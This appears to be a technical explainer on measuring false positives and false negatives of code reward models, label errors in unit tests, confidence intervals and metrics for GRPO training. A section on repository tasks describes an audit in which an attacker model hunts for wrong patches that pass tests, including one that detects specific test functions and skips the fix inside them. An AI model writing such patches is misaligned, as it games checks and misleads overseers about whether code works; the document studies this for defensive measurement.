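# False positives and false negatives in reward models for code: measuring them, and what they do to reinforcement learning

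## How a reward model scores code, and what counts as an error

A reward model for code is a language model that reads a programming task and a program, then scores the program without running it. The score is meant to be higher the more likely the program is to be correct. Developers use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which another language model writes programs and is trained to make high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model can give a wrong program a high score or a correct program a low one, and these two errors affect training differently.

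### One step of training

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. A training step starts with a task, such as a programming contest problem, and the policy writes several programs for it. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which built a reward model for such problems, sampled eight programs per task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training algorithm described here, sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question. A checker, meaning anything that grants the reward, then gives each program a number.

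The algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, compares each reward with the average of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of program $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $A_i$ is the program's advantage. The update makes the program's tokens more likely on similar tasks if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap on each update and a penalty for moving away from a reference model keep the policy from changing too fast.

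Suppose the policy writes eight programs. The checker accepts two, which get a reward of 1, and rejects six, which get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted program has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If one of the accepted programs is wrong, it still gets the same advantage as the correct one, and nothing later in the step corrects this. If a correct program is rejected, the policy becomes a little less likely to write it again. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, observes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

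The formula also gives rarer successes larger advantages. When the checker accepts only one program in eight, that program's advantage is +2.65, compared with +0.58 for each accepted program when it accepts six. A mistaken acceptance therefore changes the policy most on difficult tasks, where few other programs pass and quite possibly none of them is correct. When all eight programs receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task in that step.

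### Tests, judges and reward models

Unit tests are the oldest kind of checker. They run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, and the reward is usually 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a 2026 survey of rewards for code, treats execution as the most faithful reward for code generation wherever tests exist. Test results are sometimes wrong too, and these errors matter more because reward models usually learn from labels that tests supply.

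An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to assess code, with no special training for doing so. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) gives the judge the task description and the program, and asks it to answer "Yes" if the program meets the requirements and "No" otherwise.

A reward model, by contrast, has had training on programs whose correctness somebody has already established. It comes in two common forms.

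The pairwise form follows the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons from 1952. Its training data are pairs of programs for the same task, a correct one $c^+$ and a wrong one $c^-$. The reward model gives each a score $r(q, c)$, where $q$ is the task, and the gap between the scores determines the probability that $c^+$ is the better program. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

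$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(q, c^+) - r(q, c^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If the two programs score equally, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.05 if the correct program scores three points higher, and rises to 3.05 if the wrong one does. Zhu and colleagues took 52,574 pairs from an earlier training run that used unit tests, counting a program as correct if it passed every test and wrong if it failed any. They then added pairs in which the wrong program was a solution to some other task, because a policy might otherwise earn reward with good code unrelated to the question.

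The yes/no form needs no pairs. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a model on the records of coding agents, which are language models that work through a software repository to fix a reported issue. The reward model reads the whole record and outputs a single token, YES if the agent resolved the issue and NO if it did not. The score comes from the log probabilities $l_y$ and $l_n$ of those two tokens:

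$$r = \frac{e^{l_y}}{e^{l_y} + e^{l_n}}$$

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.72 and NO a probability of 0.18, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18), or 0.8. Developers can read this score as the probability that the work is correct, but that reading is accurate only if the model is well calibrated.

Judges and reward models are overlapping categories. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a model specifically to assess coding agents, but it writes an analysis before answering yes or no, much as a prompted judge would.

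### A wrong program that looks right

Take this task: given a list of numbers and a length k, return the largest sum of k neighbouring numbers. A policy might write:

```python
def best_window(a, k):
    total = best = sum(a[:k])
    for i in range(k, len(a) - 1):
        total += a[i] - a[i - k]
        best = max(best, total)
    return best
```

The loop should run to `len(a)`, but the `- 1` stops it one position early, so it never examines the last window. With k = 2, the program correctly returns 9 for `[4, 2, 7, 1]`, but it returns 3 instead of 5 for `[1, 2, 3]`.

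The rest of the code is standard. The running total is the textbook method, and `len(a) - 1` is a correct bound in the many loops that look one element ahead. A checker that only reads the code has to work out that this loop is not one of them. A small test suite can also miss the bug if the best window never comes last in its tests.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) includes a manual analysis of misjudgements by eight models. The largest share of the false positives, 37%, came from wrong behaviour that the judge had not caught, such as a missing check for null values that the task explicitly required. In 19% of the false negatives, the judge misinterpreted a statement in the code. In others, it rejected correct code because the definition of a code element was not in view, although the element belonged to the standard Java library.

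Zhu and colleagues report a case in which their own reward model scored a wrong program above a correct one. Given a row of black and white balls, the task is to find the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that moves all the black balls to the right. The correct program goes through the row from the left and, at each white ball, adds the number of black balls it has already passed. The wrong program does the same from the right, so it counts the swaps needed to move the black balls to the left. For a row of one black ball followed by one white ball, the correct answer is 1, but the wrong program returns 0. The reward model scored the correct program 3.97 and the wrong one 7.53. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those scores give a 97% probability that the wrong program is the better of the two. The wrong program is more than twice as long and has comments throughout, which may have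 raised its score.

### Counting the errors

A checker's errors are counted against each program's true label, which is whether the program does what the task requires. A false positive is a wrong program that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a correct program that the checker rejects. Both terms depend on the checker's verdict, so the same wrong program can be a false positive for one checker and be correctly rejected by another.

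Hu and Chong publish enough detail to fill in a complete table. They ran their trained model on 43,445 records of coding agents at work and used the unit test results as the true labels.

| True label | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24,499 | 4,242 (false negatives) | 28,741 |
| Wrong | 5,278 (false positives) | 9,426 | 14,704 |

The false-positive rate, or FPR, is the share of wrong programs that the checker accepts: 5,278 / 14,704, or 35.9%. The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of correct programs that it rejects: 4,242 / 28,741, or 14.8%. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, write the same quantities as conditional probabilities. With $r^*$ for the true label and $\tilde{r}$ for the checker's verdict, both either 0 or 1:

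$$\text{FPR} = P(\tilde{r} = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \text{FNR} = P(\tilde{r} = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$$

Each error rate is calculated within one row of the table, so the FPR is the share of wrong programs that are accepted. It is easily confused with the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is 18% in the table (5,278 of 29,777) and depends heavily on how good the policy is. If only one program in ten were correct and the two error rates stayed the same, 79% of accepted programs would be wrong. A policy may well have a success rate that low at the start of training on hard tasks.

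Youden's index, J, puts both rates into one number:

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

J equals the acceptance rate for correct programs minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. In the table, J is 85.2% minus 35.9%, or 0.49. A perfect checker has a J of 1. A checker with a J of 0 accepts correct and wrong programs equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about correctness. A negative J means the checker accepts wrong programs more often than correct ones. When errors are random, J also determines how much of the training signal remains.

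Accuracy can hide how poorly a checker separates correct code from incorrect code. Before training, the language model underneath SWE-Critix had an accuracy of 57%, even though it accepted nearly everything. Of the 37,159 verdicts that Hu and Chong could extract from its answers, only 68 were rejections, and its J on those verdicts was about 0.003. It still reached 57% because most of the records were correct.

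Papers define "false positive" and "false negative" differently. Zhu and colleagues call a program a false positive only if it scores highest in its group but fails its tests, and a false negative only if it scores lowest but passes. They found 347 false positives and 166 false negatives. These counts are useful for studying a reward model's worst misrankings, but they can't be converted into an FPR or an FNR. They even label the wrong ball-sorting program, which scored 7.53, a "true negative".

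### Scores and thresholds

The table applies only to checkers that either accept or reject. Tests and judges do this, but a reward model returns a score, such as 7.53, and someone has to choose a threshold before that score counts as an acceptance or a rejection.

Training a pairwise model doesn't establish where the threshold should go. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the training formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Zero therefore has no special meaning. Because both solutions in a pair are for the same task, the constant could even differ from one task to the next, and a score of 5 might be good for one task and poor for another.

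The two ball-sorting programs show how the threshold changes the errors even when the scores stay the same. With a threshold of 3, the checker accepts both programs, which makes one false positive. At 5, it accepts the wrong program and rejects the correct one, which makes one false positive and one false negative. At 8, it rejects both, and the only error is a false negative. A threshold of 7 would get both verdicts wrong, even though it lies between the average scores for correct programs (10.94) and wrong ones (3.77) among the training programs that Zhu and colleagues examined.

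A yes/no model's scores run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 is an obvious threshold, but it is reliable only if the scores match the actual chance that the code is correct. Shum and colleagues warn of models whose score of 0.9 corresponds to a 60% chance of being correct. Even a judge that answers in one word has something like a threshold, and the wording of the prompt can move it. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), a prompt that also asked for an explanation reduced one model's false positive rate to zero on two benchmarks, but the model rejected correct code more often. A reward model's false positive rate therefore depends on both the model and the threshold. El Mansouri and colleagues, for instance, converted continuous scores to zeros and ones before applying their correction for the two error rates.

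GRPO doesn't need a fixed threshold. It can use the raw scores and compare each one with the group's average, which serves as a threshold that varies between groups. If the two ball-sorting programs made up a whole group, the correct one would have an advantage of −1 and the wrong one +1.

### Why use a reward model when programs can be run

Running a program against good tests is a better check than a reward model's score, but many tasks have no tests. Zhu and colleagues had a language model generate 20,000 problems without test cases, then trained a policy on these and 24,000 older problems using only the reward model's scores. Good tests for such generated problems are hard to write because no trusted solution exists to supply the expected outputs.

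Tests also take time. On 467 contest problems with eight candidate programs each, a method that generated and ran eight tests per problem spent 1,496 seconds on the tests alone, while CodeScaler scored the same number of candidates in 146 seconds. The time saved adds up over a training run, though the comparison includes the time spent writing tests, which a developer with a ready-made suite would not need to do.

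Even when tests exist, they may check too little. Zhu and colleagues describe a synthetic problem about flowerbeds that allows inputs up to 30, but its tests stop at 9. A program that tries every arrangement passes all the tests, though it would run out of time on the larger inputs. Tests from real repositories can have the opposite fault. Shum and colleagues note that tests taken from GitHub are often too specific, and that some are unrelated to the issue they are supposed to check.

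The last reason is that a reward model can give graded scores. On a hard task, all eight programs may fail, and if they all get a reward of 0, the policy learns nothing from them. A reward model would still rank them, and might put a nearly correct program first. But because the average score is subtracted, at least one of the eight programs has a positive advantage unless all the scores are equal. Training then makes a wrong program more likely. Whether that helps depends on whether the reward model gave it a high score for being close to correct or for some other reason, such as its length.

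## Assembling correct and incorrect programs with reliable labels

To measure a reward model's FPR and FNR, a researcher needs a set of programs labeled correct or incorrect. Choosing the programs is difficult because a reward model detects some kinds of wrong program far more easily than others, so its FPR depends on which kinds the set contains. Reliable labels are also hard to get, since they nearly always come from unit tests, which are sometimes wrong.

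### Where the wrong programs come from

The most direct way to collect incorrect programs is to sample from the policy, run the tests and keep the failures. The reward model will have to reject programs like these during training, in roughly the same proportions. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, collected failures this way from a stronger and a weaker language model. They asked each model to solve the task, not to write a bug, and kept a failed program only if it ran. Programs that stop on a syntax error are easy to reject, so a set with many of them gives a misleadingly low FPR.

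A policy's failures have drawbacks too. They come mostly from hard tasks, while its correct programs come mostly from easy ones, so a reward model that gave low scores on hard tasks would seem to separate good code from bad. Taking one correct and one wrong program from each task prevents this. The failures also become less representative as the policy trains. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker whose FPR was 32% on wrong answers from a weak model and 83% on those from a strong one. An FPR measured on the policy's early failures may therefore be much too low for the final policy.

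An easier way to get incorrect programs is to add bugs to correct code. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a typical procedure, applied to MBPP, a set of 974 short programming tasks. A script changes the reference solution in one place by swapping a comparison or arithmetic operator, shifting a constant or a range by one, or dropping a condition. Researchers keep the changed copy, called a mutant, only if it fails at least one hidden test and the reference passes them all. This gave 7,358 incorrect programs for 726 of the tasks, each paired with the correct reference solution.

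A language model can insert the bugs instead, but it may make them too obvious. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026), which built a set of 12,629 buggy programs, reports that in early attempts the model added a comment reading "Here is the bug". A model's bugs can also become unrealistic. Choi and colleagues trained one model both to insert bugs and to repair them, and rewarded it for bugs that it could repair only some of the time. The bugs became harder, but less like the ones that people and models make in practice. After early gains, the model became worse at repairing human bugs.

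Programming contests and GitHub are both large sources of human mistakes. Contest sites have already judged each submission, and a bug fix on GitHub leaves versions of the code from before and after the fix. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, used GitHub partly because earlier test sets for code reward models contained only pairs of Python programs from a few elementary and dated collections. Human bugs are realistic, but they may be easier to catch than bugs in code written by a policy. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* reports that LLM judges were more likely to overrate code written by language models than code written by people, perhaps because human code looks less natural to them. If reward models have the same bias, testing them on human bugs will underestimate their FPR on the policy's code.

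A correct solution to one task can serve as a wrong program for another. Zhu and colleagues added such programs to their training pairs, but most are too easy for measurement, because a reward model can reject a sorting routine submitted for a shortest-path problem without following its logic. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), which concerns models that score steps of reasoning, makes the same objection to wrong examples taken from other problems. In code search, *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) similarly uses failed programs for the same problem as hard examples and unrelated programs as easy ones. Mixing easy and hard examples hides the errors that matter. If half the wrong programs came from other tasks and the reward model rejected all of them, an FPR of 40% on the other half would become 20% overall.

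### Inserted bugs compared with real ones

Inserted bugs are convenient, but they may not give the same FPR as real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared the two using twelve LLM judges and 42 designs in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Each design had a correct version, a failed attempt by a language model, and a mutant with one operator or constant changed. The judges accepted 28 of 504 failed attempts (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). They rejected the correct versions about equally often in both conditions (22% and 21%).

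Mahmud suggests that a mutant has one visibly wrong token, whereas a language model's bug sits inside code that the model generated to look right. If that holds for reward models, a test set of inserted bugs will underestimate their FPR. But the experiment rests on only 37 accepted programs, and it tested prompted judges on hardware code. Inserted bugs could also be harder to detect, because an off-by-one error in an otherwise perfect reference solution may be less noticeable than the errors in a weak policy's muddled attempt.

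Inserted bugs are therefore a doubtful substitute for the policy's own errors, which also casts doubt on anything built on them, such as the error rates that El Mansouri and colleagues estimate for their correction. Choi and colleagues found that bugs from the same source cluster together when a model represents each program as a vector, which is another reason to expect error rates to differ by source. The safest practice is to measure the FPR on the current policy's failures and report rates from any other source separately.

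### Tests that miss bugs

The usual rule is to label a program correct if it passes every test, so the labels are only as reliable as the tests. In 2023 Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, which extended HumanEval, then a standard set of short Python tasks. They generated new inputs automatically, in part by altering existing ones, and increased the number of tests about 80-fold. According to Gupta and Joshi, the added tests lowered pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes, by up to 19.3–28.9%. About 11% of HumanEval's own reference solutions were wrong.

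EvalPlus did the same for MBPP, raising the average from 3.1 tests per task to 105.4. Larger suites can still mislabel programs, however. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined 2,821 programs from a training run, all of which had passed MBPP's original tests but failed the extra ones. Only about 48% were verifiably wrong, so a researcher who treated the extra tests as ground truth would have labelled many acceptable programs as incorrect.

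The extended suites also miss bugs. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) includes an inspection of 65 mutants that had survived such tests. Nine behaved exactly like the original program, so they weren't bugs, but 49 had serious faults in edge cases. For example, one HumanEval task is to count how many times a substring occurs in a string, and no test tries the empty substring. In other cases the task itself is unclear. One MBPP problem is to merge three dictionaries, but the description doesn't specify which value to keep when a key appears twice. Adding tests can't supply a true label for such tasks, so they are best left out of the measurement.

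### How many repository tasks accept a wrong patch

In repository tasks, the program is a patch that should resolve a reported issue, and the tests come from the project's own fix. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 such tasks, screened by human annotators. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), the annotators looked only for tests that reject valid patches, so the screening could not reveal tests that accept wrong ones.

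In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for incorrect patches that pass the tests on 49 tasks from two Python projects. A language model acting as an attacker received the issue, the tests that a fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and proposed up to three candidates. Rajan ran them and checked whether those that passed behaved differently from the reference fix. For this check, a second model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the candidate's results with the reference fix's.

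The first attacker got patches through on 14 tasks, but that last step removed three of them because every passing patch was just the reference fix again. That left 11 tasks, or 22.4%. An earlier version of the audit had reported 28.6%, which other papers still quote as 28.5%. One of the wrong patches checked whether two particular test functions were running and skipped the fix only inside them.

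| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where the difference shows on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference fix (average of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the stricter count. A patch may differ from the reference on some input and still legitimately resolve the issue, but that is much less likely if the issue describes the input. Each percentage depends heavily on the attacker as well as on the tests. On R2E-Gym, a collection of repository tasks built for training, a wrong patch passed on between 2 and 4 of 16 usable tasks. The range is wide because Rajan had kept only excerpts of some attack files and couldn't run the comparison on them.

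These figures are shares of tasks that accept at least one wrong patch when someone searches for one. The share of wrong labels in ordinary data can be much lower. Rajan also checked patches in published training data that coding agents had written without being told to attack the tests. Among passing patches that were not copies of the reference fix, a reviewing model judged 5.4% of 485 to be wrong in R2E-Gym's data and 6.9% of 873 in another dataset, SWE-smith. These lower figures are more relevant to a researcher labelling a policy's programs, though a policy under training may start to attack the tests.

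### Tests that reject correct code

Tests from real projects often check details that aren't in the issue. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its models had solved inconsistently, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each task (*Patch correctness in automated program repair*, 2026). Rajan reports that at least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate for the full set is probably lower, because the selection favoured troublesome tasks.

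Running code can confirm such an error. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, had language models look for tests that required something the issue left open, such as the name of a private method. A coding agent then wrote a fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference on that one point. If the tests rejected the fix, and the models still considered it a reasonable reading of the issue, the task counted as faulty. By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks in SWE-Gym, another training collection, have tests that reject a correct fix.

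Adding tests to catch more wrong patches can also cause more correct ones to be rejected, especially if the new tests are modelled on the reference fix. In SWE-ABS, a method for strengthening SWE-bench Verified, new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks had to be revised or removed because they required details specific to the reference patch. After those changes, the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. Rajan had a language model write tests to block known wrong patches, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result also rejected the reference fix.

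Running each new test on the reference fix catches the second kind of mistake. Catching the first kind requires other correct solutions, which are harder to find. Manual repair is slow and incomplete too. In the last round of repairs to another benchmark, described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), engineers reviewed 200 suspect tasks, repaired 68, discarded 89 and kept 43 unchanged. This took 404 engineer-hours. Afterwards, Rajan's attacker still got wrong patches accepted on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

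### Writing tests against particular programs

EvalPlus adds inputs that might expose a bug. Another approach is to start from one program and search for an input that breaks it. Codeforces, a programming contest site, lets participants do this to each other's submissions and calls it hacking. *Codehacks* (2025) collects successful hacks, each an input that exposed an error the site's standard tests had missed.

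*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search with a language model agent. The agent first tries to cause errors in two tools it will use later: a validator, which checks whether an input is legal, and a program that checks whether an output is correct. It might give the validator a number above the task's limit, or give the second tool a correct but unusual answer. Whenever a tool fails, the agent patches it.

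The language model then reads the submission's code, runs it on small inputs to check for suspected bugs, and writes a generator for the attack input. Some attacks use the largest inputs allowed, some target a specific flaw in the logic, and some construct collisions for programs that depend on hashing. A hack succeeds only if the input is legal, a trusted solution handles it, and the target program fails. The trusted solution also provides the expected output, so the language model can't introduce a wrong one.

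Shi and colleagues added the successful hacks to CodeContests+, a set of contest problems whose tests other researchers had already improved. On 1,000 ordinary problems, the share of wrong programs that the tests rejected rose from 85.7% to 96.3%, so the tests' own FPR fell from 14.3% to 3.7%. The share of correct programs that passed barely changed, from 96.0% to 95.9%. The agent had targeted wrong submissions already known to have passed, so the gain may be smaller for bugs that nobody has identified.

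The method also needs a trusted solution, and newly generated tasks don't have one. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead ran several candidate solutions on each input and treated the most common output as correct. With eight candidates, this gave the right answer 94.7% of the time on an existing contest dataset. When people checked a sample of 150 generated tasks, the figure was 87.3%. If most of the candidates make the same mistake, their wrong output becomes the label.

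### What label errors do to the measured rates

A few wrong labels can have a large effect on the measured FPR. Mahmud's hardware benchmark originally had 120 pairs of correct and buggy designs. In six of them, the "buggy" design was logically equivalent to the correct one and had failed its tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Across the twelve judges, those six pairs produced 59 of the 118 apparent false positives. Removing them lowered the overall FPR from 8.2% to 4.3%.

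Labels that miss bugs have a less obvious effect. Suppose 400 of 1,000 programs are correct. The tests pass all 400, but also pass 60 of the 600 wrong ones. The reward model's verdicts are as follows.

| Program | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, passes the tests | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Wrong, passes the tests | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong, fails the tests | 130 | 410 | 540 |

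The model accepts 180 of the 600 wrong programs and rejects 20 of the 400 correct ones, so its true FPR is 30% and its true FNR is 5%. A researcher who has only the test results would count the 60 wrong programs in the middle row as correct. That leaves 540 programs labeled wrong, of which the model accepts 130, so the measured FPR is 24.1%. The measured FNR is 30 out of 460, or 6.5%, because the ten wrong programs that the model rejected and the tests passed count as false negatives.

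The measured FPR is too low because the model accepts 83% of the wrong programs that the tests miss and only 24% of the others. If $m$ is the share of wrong programs that the tests miss and $a$ is the share of those that the model accepts, then

$$\text{measured FPR} = \frac{\text{FPR} - m\,a}{1 - m}$$

With $m = 0.1$ and $a = 0.833$, this gives 24.1%. The measured FPR is below the true one whenever $a$ is larger than the true FPR, meaning that the reward model is more likely to accept an incorrect program if the tests also let it through. If the reward model's errors were unrelated to the tests' errors, it would have accepted about 18 of the 60 programs. The measured FPR would then have been correct at 30%, but the measured FNR would have risen to 13.5%, and Youden's J would have been measured as 0.57 instead of its true value of 0.65. With the shared errors, the measured J is 0.69, which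 makes the reward model look better than it is.

Reward models are likely to share errors with the tests used to evaluate them, because they usually learn from test results. If the tests seldom put the best window last, programs with the bug from the previous section, which never examine the last window, enter the training data labelled as correct, and the reward model learns to score them highly. An evaluation with similar tests then counts those high scores as correct acceptances. Zhu and colleagues found some evidence that reward models learn label errors. When they counted a program as correct for passing more than 70% of its tests, the resulting reward model did worse than one trained on the strict rule, both as a source of reward and at picking the best of several sampled programs.

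Tests that reject correct code raise the measured FPR instead. Suppose the tests in the example had also failed 40 of the correct programs and the reward model had accepted 38 of those. Those 38 would count as false positives, and the measured FPR would be 168 out of 580, or 29.0%. This is close to the true 30% only because the two kinds of label error happen to cancel.

Shared errors are hard to find by looking at disagreements between the tests and the reward model, since the two agree on these programs. A researcher has to check a sample of the programs that both accept, either by hand or with tests written to break them. In the example, 50 of the 430 such programs are wrong, so a careful check of 100 should find about 12.

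## Computing the error rates and choosing a metric

Once every program has a label, a researcher can compute a reward model's FPR and FNR by choosing a threshold and counting the errors. It is harder to know how precise these rates are, because a reward model tends to make the same mistake on several programs for one task. Many papers instead report metrics such as AUC or best-of-N selection, and a reward model can do well on these while accepting most wrong programs.

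### From scores to an interval

El Mansouri and colleagues set the threshold for a code reward model at zero, so they accepted any program with a positive score. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, the FPR was 53% and the FNR was 23.3%. Researchers who can choose the threshold might take the one with the highest J, or the lowest one that keeps the FPR under some limit. They should choose it on one set of tasks and measure the error rates on another, since a threshold fitted to the same programs makes the model look better than it is.

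Suppose a reward model accepts 106 of 200 wrong programs. Its measured FPR is 53%, but another 200 programs would give a slightly different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual standard error for a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ independent cases:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here it is 0.035. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate, from 46% to 60%.

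This formula breaks down when the sample is small or the rate is close to 0 or 1. If the model rejects none of 40 correct programs, the standard error is zero, as though the FNR were known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval for such cases. With $z = 1.96$, its two ends are:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

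For 0 rejections out of 40, the interval runs from 0 to 8.8%. In simulations with 100 observations, Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For 106 rejections out of 200, the two methods give almost the same interval.

J combines two measured rates, so it is less certain than either. If the model also rejects 47 of 200 correct programs, its FNR is 23.5% and J is 0.235. When the two samples are independent, the standard error of J is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 0.046. The interval for J runs from 0.14 to 0.33, so even with 400 labelled programs, its upper end is more than twice its lower end.

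### Several programs from one task

These intervals assume that the reward model's errors on different programs are independent. But the 200 wrong programs might come from 25 tasks with eight programs each. If the reward model misses an edge case, it may accept all eight wrong programs for a task that depends on that case.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this effect on 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics questions, marked by rule-based checkers. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53. A standard formula from survey statistics converts a correlation $\rho$ and a group size $k$ into the number of independent observations that a group is worth:

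$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Eight answers with a correlation of 0.53 are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. If errors on code were equally correlated, 200 programs from 25 tasks would be equivalent to about 42 independent ones, and the interval around 53% would widen to 38–68%.

The correlation may be different for code. Even among Xin's mathematics answers, it ranged from about zero for answers with units to 0.69 for those with square roots. Xin also points out that some of the correlation may arise because the checker makes more errors on hard questions. The cause doesn't matter for the interval, because a sample of 25 tasks may happen to include too many on which the reward model does badly, whatever makes the errors cluster.

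Sampling more programs per task helps little. At a within-task correlation of 0.53, a task provides at most as much information as 1/0.53, or 1.9, independent programs, however many the policy writes. A sample of 200 programs, two from each of 100 tasks, would provide as much information as about 131 independent programs.

Resampling whole tasks gives an interval that accounts for this correlation without estimating it separately. The researcher draws 25 tasks at random with replacement from a set of 25, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then computes the FPR, FNR and J on all the programs from the drawn tasks, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the values for each metric is its interval. The interval for J is also valid when the correct and wrong programs come from the same tasks, because each draw keeps them together.

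Miller gives a formula that does much the same thing by adding a term for each pair of results in the same cluster. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for such calculations. No correction fully makes up for having very few tasks, though. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the clustered version of the usual confidence interval also missed the true value too often when data were scarce.

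### How many programs are enough

El Mansouri and colleagues derive a sample size for estimating J, which their correction for noisy rewards depends on. Let $m$ be the number of correct programs or the number of wrong ones, whichever is smaller. To bring the estimate within a fraction $\delta$ of the true J, with a probability of at least $1 - \eta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\delta^2 J^2} \ln\frac{4}{\eta}$$

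The same result can be written as a limit on the absolute error:

$$|\hat{J} - J| \le \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(4/\eta)}{m}}$$

Their example uses answers to school mathematics problems. With 747 correct and 747 wrong answers, the estimate of J is within 0.108 of the true value at 95% confidence. That margin is 18% of J for one of the two mathematics reward models they tested and 23% for the other.

The number of programs needed grows quickly as J falls. The code reward model tested on APPS had a J of about 0.24, so an error of 0.108 would be 46% of J. According to the formula, guaranteeing an estimate within 10% of J would take about 15,600 programs of each kind.

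That is more than most researchers need, because the bound has to hold whatever the true error rates are. At the APPS rates, 747 programs of each kind give an ordinary 95% interval of ±0.047 around J. The standard error is more useful for planning. Measuring an FPR near 50% to within five points takes about 385 wrong programs. Both calculations assume independent samples, so with eight programs per task and Xin's correlation, the number of wrong programs needed rises from 385 to about 1,800.

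### The same scores under different metrics

Suppose two reward models, A and B, score the same ten programs. The programs answer two tasks, each with two correct programs and three wrong ones.

| | Scores of correct programs | Scores of wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, task 1 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 |
| Model A, task 2 | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Model B, task 1 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 |
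| Model B, task 2 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 |

Best-of-N selection keeps the highest-scoring of N programs for each task, and the metric is the share of tasks where that program is correct. Here N is five, and both models score a correct program highest on both tasks.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the correct program scores higher than a wrong program for the same task. Each task has six such pairs. Model A ranks all 12 pairs correctly, and Model B ranks seven.

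AUC uses the same comparison but usually takes pairs from the whole test set, including pairs from different tasks, and counts a tie as half. Model A gets 21 of the 24 pairs in this example right, for an AUC of 0.88. It gets the other three wrong because its scores are generally higher on task 1, where a wrong program's 0.7 exceeds the scores of both correct programs from task 2. Model B gets 14 right, for an AUC of 0.58, barely above the 0.5 expected from random scores.

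AUC is the area under the ROC curve. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines this curve as the share of correct programs accepted, plotted against the FPR, as the threshold changes. At a threshold of 0.75, Model A accepts two of the four correct programs and none of the six wrong ones. At 0.5 it accepts three correct programs and one wrong one, and at 0.25 it accepts all four correct programs and two wrong ones. J is the height of the curve above the diagonal at the chosen threshold.

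Calibration error, or ECE, treats the scores as probabilities. The researcher sorts programs into bins by score, then compares each bin's average score with the share of its programs that are correct:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{share correct}_b - \text{average score}_b\big|$$

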